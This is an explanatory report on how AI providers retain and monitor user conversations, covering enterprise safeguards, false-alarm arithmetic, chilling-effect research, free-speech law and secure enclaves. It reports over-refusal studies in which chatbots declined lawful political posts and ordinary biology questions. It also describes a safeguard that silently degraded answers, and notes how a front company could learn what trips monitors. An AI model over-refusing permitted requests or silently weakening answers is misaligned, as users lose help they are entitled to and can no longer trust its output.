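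Anthropic confirmed the change at the start of September and called the new system Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including an association of the largest US banks. A customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags to the customer. The customer's own staff investigate them, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. EFS is free, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage.

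This answers the banks' objection quite well, because their security teams are already cleared to read the material. It suits smaller organisations less. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that "the alert queue is now yours to staff", and a hospital with one security engineer would be asking that engineer to investigate alerts about their own work.

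Employees may not gain any privacy either. Under the June rule, a flagged conversation went to a stranger at Anthropic who probably had no interest in the person who wrote it, whereas under EFS it can go to the employer. A nurse who asked Claude how to report unsafe staffing would probably rather have the stranger read the conversation than the employer. EFS is used to detect serious misuse, so that question should not be flagged, but the employer controls the stored conversations as well as the flags.

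EFS is also a better defence against a thief or a rogue employee than against a dishonest customer. If a state gets access through a front company and the flags go only to that company, the state will learn which of its requests looked suspicious, and Anthropic would need another way to find out. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers who use zero retention, but it has the least history on those customers.

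### What now applies to Fable and to Mythos

Press reports differed on how much Anthropic had conceded. According to Willing's headline, Anthropic dropped the retention requirement for both Mythos and Fable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* says the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use "Mythos-class" models. Anthropic also uses that phrase for Fable, which may have caused some of the confusion.

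Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes the 5.2 versions released in November, still sets a default of at least 30 days' storage for every version of Fable and Mythos. While EFS rolls out, eligible organisations can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention for their own internal business applications. The page lists no version of Mythos under this temporary option. Anthropic can change or withdraw the option, including in response to misuse.

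If the hospital uses Fable, it may be able to avoid having its data stored by asking Anthropic or its cloud company for the exemption. If its engineer gets Mythos through the lowest tier of the Cyber Verification Program, the 30-day rule applies. The stricter rule for Mythos makes sense for limiting misuse, but it also means Anthropic keeps records of the most sensitive security work by default.

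Anthropic keeps conversations for at least thirty days, and can keep them longer if they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the company can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy.

The temporary option is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said in August. If a stored window is essential for catching sophisticated attacks, customers with zero retention and no EFS are a gap in the defences. Anthropic may think large, well-known companies pose a small enough risk to accept for a few months. That would be reasonable, but it would mean that storage was never essential for every customer.

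### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's ordinary terms are much like Anthropic's. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and the results of its classifiers. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Businesses can apply to have their content left out of the logs, and those approved become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

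OpenAI developed Private Safety Processing, introduced in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), to spot patterns without keeping the text. Automated systems look across a customer's related conversations, which stay in storage that the customer controls. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. Software could analyse text that the company's staff can't see in several ways, and when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had explained its method or published an independent audit. OpenAI has since issued a technical white paper.

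OpenAI now lists several arrangements for approved customers:

| Arrangement | Where the content stays | Who at OpenAI can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention | Nowhere, once the request is finished, on eligible services | Nobody |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Nobody, unless the customer shares it |
| Private Retention | Encrypted, on servers that OpenAI manages | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
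| Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | Human reviewers |

Customers can't always choose among these. After telling particular customers in writing, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for them and move those customers to one of the last two arrangements. It uses Safety Retention only when it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI's promise of zero retention is therefore firmer than Anthropic's was in June, but still conditional.

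Private Safety Processing also creates a problem for customers the software wrongly flags. OpenAI can act on a label without seeing the conversation behind it, and the customer can appeal by sharing the relevant content. An innocent law firm might then have to choose between losing access and showing OpenAI the documents it had bought zero retention to protect.

Neither company's new system is designed for individuals. Axios notes that OpenAI's controls don't cover its consumer plans, even paid ones, and EFS is for enterprises. The ordinary rules still apply to a freelance journalist or graduate student with a personal subscription.

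### How many innocent conversations a reviewer reads

Both companies say software does most of the reviewing. A worked example, in which all the numbers are invented, illustrates how many conversations people might still read.

Suppose people send a model 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would produce 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. If human reviewers spent ten minutes on every alert, the provider would need more than 200 of them working full-time, and over 99.9% of the flagged requests they read would be harmless.

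The provider can put a second automated check between the classifier and the reviewers. If it passes on 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 108 alerts a day, of which about 8 are real. Three people could handle that. But the provider now misses two of the ten harmful requests instead of one, and reviewers still read about 100 innocent conversations a day, or 36,500 a year.

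Which flagged requests the provider stores matters just as much. If it kept every request flagged by the first classifier for two years after flagging, it would eventually hold about 7.3 million innocent requests. If it kept only those that the second check also flagged, it would hold about 73,000.

A stored window is most useful at this second stage. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests a month can expect about one false flag. Ten or more would look very suspicious if errors were independent, since the chance would be about one in nine million, but they are not. Someone who studies toxins will set off the same classifier every week for the same innocent reason, so a system that only counts flags will pick out the specialist ahead of the occasional attacker. History helps only if the second check examines what the requests have in common and whether a legitimate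 job explains them.

Vetting can make the model much safer but the alerts less reliable. If it keeps out nine of the ten attackers but leaves the amount of honest traffic unchanged, a larger share of the alerts will be false, because there are as many innocent people as before and only one attacker to find. Vetting improves the alerts only if it also makes the group much smaller. The last column below assumes that the provider blocks risky requests from the public and gives the restricted abilities to a vetted group that sends 100,000 requests a day.

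| Per day, invented figures | No vetting | Vetting, same honest traffic | Vetting, small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total requests | 10 million | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Harmful requests | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| False alerts from the first classifier | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| False alerts that reach a reviewer | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| True alerts that reach a reviewer | 8.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of reviewed alerts that are true | 7.5% | 0.8% | 45% |

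In the last column, a reviewer reads about two conversations a day, and nearly half of them are real misuse. That would be a strong argument for vetting, since the same detection rate would require a much smaller loss of privacy.

The 0.1% false-alarm rate is too low for such a group. Vetted security testers write attack code for a living, so their honest requests look like misuse. If the classifier flagged 5% of those requests, reviewers would get about 50 false alerts a day, and the share of alerts that were correct would fall to 1.6%. Strangers would then read this small group's work fairly often.

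The provider does know more about them, however. It can compare a testing firm's requests with the work described in the firm's application, and it can ask the firm's security contact whether a job is authorised. For many alerts, asking would be quicker than reading the conversation and would reveal less. This wouldn't work if the whole firm were a front, so the provider would still have to read some conversations, but it could do so only as a last step.

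### The Copenhagen case

The discussion so far assumes that reviewers read conversations only to look for misuse, but in autumn 2026 a biologist raised the possibility that a provider could also learn something valuable from those conversations.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA data for 21 hours. In viruses that infect bacteria, they found a partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside a known enzyme. The layout resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said Claude found it autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

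Mario Rodríguez Mestre used Claude extensively during a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) says Mestre kept unpublished work on a private Claude account, including dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems. Mestre considers Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from Mestre's conversations with Claude.

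In a New York Times story on the dispute, reprinted by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic denied training Claude on user transcripts and said its biology team can't access them. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. In Hunt's CNN story, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater degree than Anthropic suggested.

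Independent discovery is also the simplest explanation. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and two groups that look closely at the DNA around it could well notice the same repeats. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's statement that nobody looked at Mestre's account and on Mestre's description of what was in it.

If Anthropic keeps the same kind of access log for private accounts as it does for business data on its strongest models, an independent auditor could check the entries for Mestre's account, with Mestre's permission. Finding no entries would be strong evidence that nobody had read the drafts, as long as the auditor also confirmed that employees had no other way to reach the data. Providers should keep such logs longer than the conversations they cover, because a provider that deletes both after 30 days can no longer show that it behaved well.

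An access log would not rule out training, because software can copy millions of conversations into a training set without anyone opening one. To rule it out, the auditor would need to search the training data for Mestre's text and compare the date of the conversations with the date the data was collected. Anthropic's pledge never to train on enterprise data without explicit permission doesn't apply here, because this was a private account.

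The agents' records would test Mestre's preferred explanation. According to Recul, Anthropic says its staff contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work, while the agents narrowed more than 200,000 enzymes to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20 written reports. The full prompt and the record of those steps would show how much the agents had to work out for themselves. Anthropic could also give the same prompt to a model trained before Mestre's conversations. If that model also found the repeats, it would show that Claude hadn't needed Mestre's work, but someone could still have used it.

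Mestre could also provide dated drafts, which could establish who saw the pattern first. An outside biologist could compare them confidentially with Anthropic's paper. Matching conclusions would prove little, because both groups were describing the same viruses. A shared mistake, or the same arbitrary choice about where a repeat begins, would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

Anthropic holds most of this evidence, and a user with a doubt like Mestre's has no obvious way to make the company produce it. Mestre has told reporters that the doubt can't be proved, and has stopped using Claude.

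## How monitoring affects what users say and ask

Mestre stopped using Claude after becoming unsure who could see the drafts. Others who are unsure may keep using a chatbot but leave some questions out. Nobody can count these unsent questions the way a provider can count the requests it refuses and the accounts it suspends.

Monitoring and screening can burden lawful expression in three ways. A provider may refuse a lawful request. It may also punish the user for making one, by suspending the account or reporting the user to the police. Finally, a user who fears either outcome may never make the request, which researchers call a chilling effect.

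Loss of privacy is a separate harm from limits on what users say and ask. If a classifier blocks a question and the provider deletes the text at once, the user loses an answer but nobody learns anything about them. Someone who decides not to ask also keeps their privacy. A user whose conversation is reviewed without their knowledge loses privacy, but has still said everything they wanted to say. Protecting privacy therefore doesn't always reduce the limits on speech. For example, zero data retention doesn't help a biologist whose questions the classifier blocks as they arrive.

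### When the provider refuses

Refusals are the easiest of these burdens to measure, because a researcher can send a model lawful prompts and count how many it answers. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, sent 64 controversial but lawful prompts to each of eight models. Some asked for the arguments people make for a position, and others for a Facebook post promoting it. The topics included transgender athletes, blame for the war in Ukraine and whether COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. xAI's Grok 4 answered every prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 80%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered 73% and Alibaba's Qwen3 answered 53%.

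Claude accepted every request for arguments, so all its refusals concerned the posts. Losing help with posts matters little to a fluent writer but more to somebody campaigning in a second language. The percentages are probably out of date, because companies have since replaced these models and refusals had already become rarer between the think tank's 2024 and 2025 tests.

In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor describes how members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten models from six companies for satirical poems and protest flyers about governments and their leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five repressive countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and 14% of requests about five freer ones. Some models cited a rule against criticising any world leader, then criticised leaders of freer countries. The requests came from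 Australia and most of the servers were in the United States, so the repressive countries' laws did not obviously apply. Suzor does not know the cause and thinks carelessness could explain much of the pattern.

Refusals like these seem to come mostly from how companies train their models rather than from a misuse screen. They matter for output-only access because someone with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing, while someone who receives only outputs has to accept the refusal or go elsewhere.

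Misuse screens can also block ordinary questions. When Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, Silicon Canals reported that questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer went to a weaker model. Anthropic said in August that the alternative was holding back the whole model for weeks or months. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, since a blocked biology student could still ask Opus and everyone else got the new model sooner.

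Users can deal with a restriction much more easily when they are told about it. Someone who sees the switching notice described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* can rephrase the question or try another company's model. The short-lived safeguard that degraded Fable 5's answers on AI development gave users no notice. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune. But a researcher who received a weakened answer had no reason to look for a better one, and users who learned of the safeguard had some reason to doubt answers it had not affected.

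### When the provider punishes

Developers give themselves broad powers to punish users. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy alone listed 69 prohibited uses, and nine developers restricted political content. The policies typically let a developer limit a user's queries or ban the account, and the developer alone decides what counts as a violation.

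Klyman also found that developers rarely explain how they enforce these rules, so outsiders can't tell how often they ban users who did nothing wrong. At OpenAI, a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat to the police, according to a company statement quoted by Futurism. The team will sometimes have to judge from a few pages of text whether a person is planning violence or writing about it.

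A suspension restricts speech more than a refusal does, because it also stops the user from asking about anything else. A novelist might lose a chatbot they also use for tax questions and letters to the school over one misread chapter.

### Why people might stop asking

According to the chilling-effect argument, users who know or suspect that somebody is watching them avoid some lawful subjects because they expect to suffer if the watcher misreads them. Other people then lose the articles, repairs or ideas that would have come from the questions these users didn't ask.

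Users' awareness of monitoring is patchy. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports on a comparison of consumer AI assistants in which only Google's Gemini prominently warned users that a reviewer might see what they type. The same article says that companies can keep reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, found that interviewees were often unsure or wrong about what happened to their data. They also cite interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support, many of whom thought that US medical privacy law protected their conversations. People who wrongly believe their chats are confidential will speak freely, at least until they learn otherwise. This puts providers in an awkward position, because telling users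 honestly about monitoring may increase the chilling effect.

Any one user is unlikely to suffer the harm they fear. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But a user may have little to gain from a passing question about nerve agents, so even a very small risk of losing their account could put them off. Some people also fear being understood correctly, and more accurate classifiers would not reassure them. For example, a woman asking about abortion in a state that bans it may worry that a prosecutor will understand exactly what she was asking.

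The claim that silence harms others is the hardest to test, but it is easy to see how it could. If the hospital's engineer is too nervous to describe the flaw in the patient records software, the patients are at risk. Public debate about terrorism is also likely to be worse if people avoid reading about the subject, as some researchers think they did in 2013.

### Wikipedia and Google after 2013

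In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency contractor, that described the agency's internet surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) used the sudden publicity as a natural experiment. Penney took the terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media and found 48 matching Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The articles drew over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

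Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. That fall could have reflected an existing decline, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and found an immediate drop of more than 30%. The drop was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had attracted huge numbers of readers because of two wars in Gaza.

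Leaving out the Hamas article also changed the long-term result. The trend in views showed no significant change after June 2013 when the article was included, but without it, a rise of about 41,000 views a month became a fall of about 26,000. Penney had a good reason to exclude the article, but a claim about a lasting chilling effect shouldn't depend so heavily on one page.

Some of the immediate drop had nothing to do with terrorism, as views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in the same month. Penney subtracts this and attributes the remaining 10 percentage points to something other than ordinary changes in traffic. However, *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, notes that the study counted only desktop views of the terrorism-related articles while readers were moving to phones. Penney's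 figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered every platform, so the two series were not quite comparable. The move to phones could explain a slow decline in desktop views but would not easily explain a sudden fall.

Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That was higher than the average when they were asked whether reading about the topics would get them into trouble, but below the midpoint. The typical person did not expect to stop reading, which would fit monitoring mainly deterring a nervous minority.

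Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in Google searches. US searches for government-sensitive terms fell by 5%, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker says that users in America's main trading partners also searched less for personal terms such as "eating disorder". She says she can't tell from the data whether they switched to another search engine. Some people evidently did, because traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, rose sharply from June 2013. The fall in Google searches therefore overstates how much people stopped searching altogether.

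### Experiments on watching people

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of other events happening at the same time. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues studied 827 German-speaking internet users in Switzerland over six weeks in 2023. Every three days, participants received a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. A random 70% of the time, the material focused on how companies or governments track people's data. For example, one control article covered new abortion bans in US states, and the matching article on tracking covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans.

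After reading about tracking, participants were less comfortable sharing opinions, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of being comfortable fell by 13% for searching for information and by 23% for answering a personal question. If 70% of people would otherwise have been comfortable, a 13% fall in the odds lowers that to about 67%. These effects are small and mostly concern how people felt at that moment. Participants who happened to receive more tracking articles overall were not consistently less comfortable than the others.

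There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, the articles barely increased participants' sense of being watched, from an average of 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5, because most already felt watched. An experiment like this can't measure how much that feeling had already inhibited them. Second, an article about women deleting apps describes a frightening consequence as well as surveillance, so some of the effect may come from the consequence.

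Reminders of surveillance made people in an authoritarian state less willing to answer political questions. In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa (2025) questioned 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Some first read a reminder of government surveillance, others read an assurance that their answers were private, and a control group read neither. The reminder raised the share who chose "prefer not to answer" by 3.3 percentage points on sensitive questions, but had no effect on a harmless question about working hours. The assurance of privacy didn't make people more willing to answer, which suggests that a provider's promise of encryption may not undo the fear that monitoring creates.

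Innocent people who don't object to surveillance can also censor themselves. In an earlier experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University, reported by Reason magazine, people who thought government monitoring was necessary were less likely to comment online, even when they believed most people agreed with them.

Other studies found little or no chilling effect. Festic and colleagues list an Austrian experiment in which teaching 500 students about data collection did not make them more guarded. They also list a Hong Kong survey in which a new national security law had no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. People there who opposed the government feared the law more, but they responded by protecting their privacy and became more politically active. On this evidence, chilling effects are real but usually small on average, and some people react in the opposite way.

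### What chatbot users do

Recent studies mostly show that people keep using chatbots despite the privacy risks. Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, half of them in states that ban abortion. Participants named many risks, including government surveillance and the use of their conversations for training. Most accepted those risks because the answers were useful, and few took precautions beyond sharing less or deleting their data. Abortion was the main exception. Participants feared that a record of their questions about it could lead to prosecution, and they were much less willing to share details.

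*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) also found that most interviewees did nothing to protect their privacy during emotional conversations. A few typed instead of using voice mode because they thought they would reveal more by talking.

In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of June 2026, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something that they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has a reason to publicise such figures, but this one doesn't fit a simple account in which fear of monitoring keeps users quiet. People may find it less embarrassing to tell a chatbot something than to tell a doctor in person.

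These studies recruited chatbot users, so they leave out people who gave up on chatbots entirely. They also don't compare people who know about a misuse check with people who don't. A provider could make this comparison by randomly varying how prominently its apps describe the monitoring and then counting conversations on sensitive subjects. But to count them, it would have to sort users' conversations by subject, and many users would object to that too.

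### From governments to companies

A company's monitoring for misuse should frighten users less than a government's, because a company can't imprison anyone and its users can often go to a competitor. But the company reads whole conversations instead of a few search terms, and refusals remind users that something is checking what they write. Users in a trusted access programme have also given the company their names and perhaps their passport details.

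Festic and colleagues' material covered tracking by companies as well as state surveillance. In another experiment on their list, Stoycheff showed 540 Americans a website notice about either tracking cookies or content moderation. Both notices annoyed or worried people, but only the tracking notice had a chilling effect. If this carries over to chatbots, users may mind being visibly refused less than having their conversations silently recorded.

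A German study on the same list examined something closer to a company's misuse checks. In 2017 Germany passed a law that made large social networks remove illegal posts quickly. Researchers compared more than 7 million comments on political parties' Facebook pages from before and after the law took effect. Platforms deleted slightly more comments, but the researchers found no other change that suggested users were censoring themselves. However, these users had chosen to speak in public, so they may be harder to deter than someone asking a medical question in private.

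The results from Wikipedia and Kazakhstan probably apply best when users think a company's records could reach a government that would punish them. That would explain why Kaleva and colleagues' participants were relaxed about most health topics but worried about abortion. For everyday subjects, the average effect seems likely to be a few percentage points or less. A small average effect can still include a serious loss among toxicologists or security researchers, whose work routinely looks suspicious.

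### The case for narrow checks

Supporters of monitoring can reply that a well-designed system burdens very little speech. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes rules that would let automated systems scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as building a biological weapon. The provider would delete what it collected after a set period, and the police could not use it to pursue lesser offences. Anthropic already limits Fable's screens to a short list of subjects: offensive hacking, much dual-use biology, some frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. People with professional reasons to ask about these subjects can apply for vetting.

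Most users never write about these subjects, so the reply is right about how much speech is affected. Whether the burden is fair depends on who the other users are and whether vetting helps them.

**A novelist writing about an attack** needs suspense, believable characters and roughly correct technical detail. A thriller about a hospital held to ransom doesn't need working malware. The screens would rarely block anything important to such a writer, and when they did, a weaker model could usually write the scene. Vetting would not help, since the cyber programme is for people who do security work. The greater danger is that months of notes on a fictional shooting look like months of planning a real one. Keeping checks narrow in this case depends on the reviewer, who should look at the rest of the manuscript and perhaps ask the writer before suspending the account.

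The reply is weaker for **a journalist checking a claim that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory**. Models will usually summarise the debate over the virus's origin, but to judge the evidence, the journalist has to ask what an engineered virus would look like and what the laboratory's experiments could have produced. Fable may send these virology questions to Opus 5. Among the seven companies with rules on hate speech, The Future of Free Speech found no clear exemption for journalists, only a vague clause at Google allowing exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. Biology vetting is for life science professionals, so the journalist would have to ask a virologist, a member of the profession whose conduct is in dispute, to put the questions to the model.

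Narrow screens for malware and pathogens do not flag most of what **a dissident who cannot give a name** wants to write, such as a protest flyer. The refusals that the Oversight Board found are a bigger obstacle, and limiting the classifiers would not remove them. The dissident may also want to know whether a government has put spyware on their phone, but detailed malware analysis falls under Anthropic's lowest cyber tier, which requires identification. Looser limits in return for vetting therefore do not help this person, and a record of the request could be dangerous if the government obtained it. Karpa's results suggest that a reassuring privacy notice would not be enough.

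**A critic of the provider** can use the provider's own model to write a hostile essay, and nothing on Anthropic's list would stop this. Testing the model is harder, because a researcher who suspects that the published summaries misrepresent the model's reasoning might try to draw out the original, and Anthropic blocks such attempts without offering a weaker model instead. Anthropic has a legitimate reason, since competitors could use the reasoning to copy the model. But Klyman warns that strictly enforcing use policies can shut out independent researchers. The company being criticized would also decide who gets an exemption, and the critic can't take this work to a competitor, because only one company has the model. An outside body that could approve such research and hear appeals would help more than a narrower classifier.

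Narrow checks therefore keep the burden small for most people, and they are mostly acceptable to the novelist. Vetting fails the other three for different reasons, and only the dissident's problem is mainly about identification.

### Free-speech law in the United States

Typing a prompt counts as speech under US law, and a law that punished Americans for asking a question would face a serious First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court has also long recognised a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before they could receive foreign communist propaganda. The justices thought that having to ask would deter people, an early version of the chilling-effect argument.

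Whether outputs are protected speech is less settled. A model has no constitutional rights, so the argument for protection relies on the rights of the company that shaped the model or the users who want to read its answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a chatbot company invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Any protection would have limits. Appeals courts have treated computer code as speech while allowing governments to regulate what the code does, so code for a working attack would get less protection than an essay about attacks.

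None of this gives a user a constitutional claim against Anthropic or OpenAI for refusing to answer. The First Amendment restrains governments, and in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) the Supreme Court held that a private company does not become subject to it merely by hosting other people's speech. A provider may have a stronger claim that a law forcing its model to answer violates its own rights, because the Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choices about which posts to carry can be protected expression. That argument might fail, though, since a chatbot is not much like a news feed.

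The legal position changes when a government requires the checks. If Congress ordered providers to block certain subjects, it would be restricting speech based on its content. Courts normally uphold such laws only if they serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. A ban on instructions for making a pandemic virus would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups. A ban on most virology questions would affect far more innocent people and be much harder to defend.

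A law that only required providers to keep records would be difficult to challenge on free-speech grounds. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from people who said the army's surveillance of political activity chilled their speech, because they had not shown a specific harm to themselves. A person who merely stops asking questions might therefore have no case, even if research like Penney's showed that many others had stopped too.

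Officials can also press companies without passing a law. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that they may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it into suppressing speech they dislike. Proving a threat is difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their social media posts lost because they could not show that the government was likely to cause them future harm. De Mello Barreto cites Mark Zuckerberg's regret over giving in to official pressure during the pandemic, and expects companies to comply too readily when the legal limits are unclear.

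Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether the government or the company caused a refusal. Fable returned with a classifier to block the technique that had prompted the government's action. A security researcher whose harmless request now triggers that classifier might blame the government, while Anthropic could answer that it would have fixed the weakness anyway. It would be very hard to prove who was right because the researcher sees only a broad refusal category.

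Klyman notes that Chinese rules adopted in 2023 require providers to warn, restrict or suspend users who break the law. Later guidance lists 31 risks that providers must guard against, including subversion of state power. A Chinese provider's misuse checks are therefore part of the state's control of speech, and the results from Kazakhstan apply with few adjustments.

### Human-rights law in Europe

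Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. A government that restricts it must act under a clear law, pursue an aim listed in the article, and show that the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. The Convention binds states, but unlike the First Amendment it can also oblige them to protect people's expression from private parties. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), however, campaigners turned away by a private shopping centre lost their case because they had other ways to reach the public. A user refused by one chatbot would probably lose for the same reason, at least while comparable models remain available.

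European courts have been more willing than American ones to count fear of surveillance as a harm. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications. One of its concerns was that people would feel they were under constant surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's mass interception of communications violated the right to free expression (Article 10) because journalists' confidential material had too little protection. A European government that ordered AI companies to store everyone's prompts would have to answer both objections.

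Companies can also apply these standards voluntarily. The Future of Free Speech used a similar test from the UN's human-rights treaties to grade providers' rules on disinformation. None of the seven companies with such rules fully explained what harm the rules were meant to prevent. Misuse screens for weapons and hacking should do better on that point because the harm is obvious. Necessity is harder to establish, because a provider would have to show that neither a narrower screen nor a less revealing way of monitoring would have been as effective.

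## Technical ways to monitor without exposing users

On ordinary servers, only the provider's own rules keep its staff from reading the prompts that a misuse classifier processes. Engineers have proposed several ways to replace those rules with hardware or mathematical safeguards that users can check, and some are already in use. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技), describes this as a shift from promising not to look at customers' data to building systems in which the company can't see it.

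### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a processor or server that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, notes that this holds even if the provider has root access (full administrative control of the server). Ordinary encryption doesn't give this protection, because it covers data on its way to the server or on a disk, and the server has to decrypt the prompt before the model can use it.

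The user also needs to know which program is running inside the enclave, since the program could simply send every prompt to the provider. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware saying exactly which software is running, deals with this. A request then goes through five steps:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and settings inside it.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's maker vouches for.
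3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of software versions it trusts.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that enclave can decrypt it. If they don't, the device sends nothing.
5. The misuse classifier and the model both run inside the enclave, which encrypts the answer for the user.

This hides the prompt and the answer from the provider's staff, from the cloud company that owns the machine and from a hacker who has broken into the rest of the network. The provider still sees which account sent the request, when it was sent and roughly how long it was.

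Allen and colleagues compare such a system to a black box that conceals everything by default and reveals selected data to certain people. The program inside determines what gets revealed. A classifier in an enclave could be programmed to send the provider a one-word alert or the whole conversation, and the hardware would protect either version equally well.

Apple has used this approach since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for its servers in a public log that nobody can edit without detection, and iPhones send data only to servers running that software. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. Apple's staff cannot log in to a running server, and only logs in formats fixed in advance can leave it. Meta has built a similar service for AI features in WhatsApp.

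Apple has an advantage over most AI companies because it makes both the phone and the server. If the hospital's engineer uses Claude in a web browser, the provider supplies the web page, and a dishonest provider could leave out the checks. The hospital would need separate software from someone it trusts. Apple's servers also delete each request after answering it, so Apple's design doesn't show how to catch misuse that develops over several weeks.

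In June 2025, Anthropic published *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which describes a research design rather than a product. The prompt stays encrypted until it reaches an isolated virtual machine, where a small program called a loader decrypts it and passes it to the chips that run the model. The loader accepts only code that a secure build system has signed. The design can also keep the model's weights encrypted everywhere else, which helps protect the developer from theft as well as the user from snooping.

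OpenAI is closer to offering a product. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), the company announced on 25 November that it was piloting, with a small group of business customers, a service that processes prompts in "attested confidential environments". The service is still an early test version, and 凤凰网科技 notes that OpenAI hasn't published a price.

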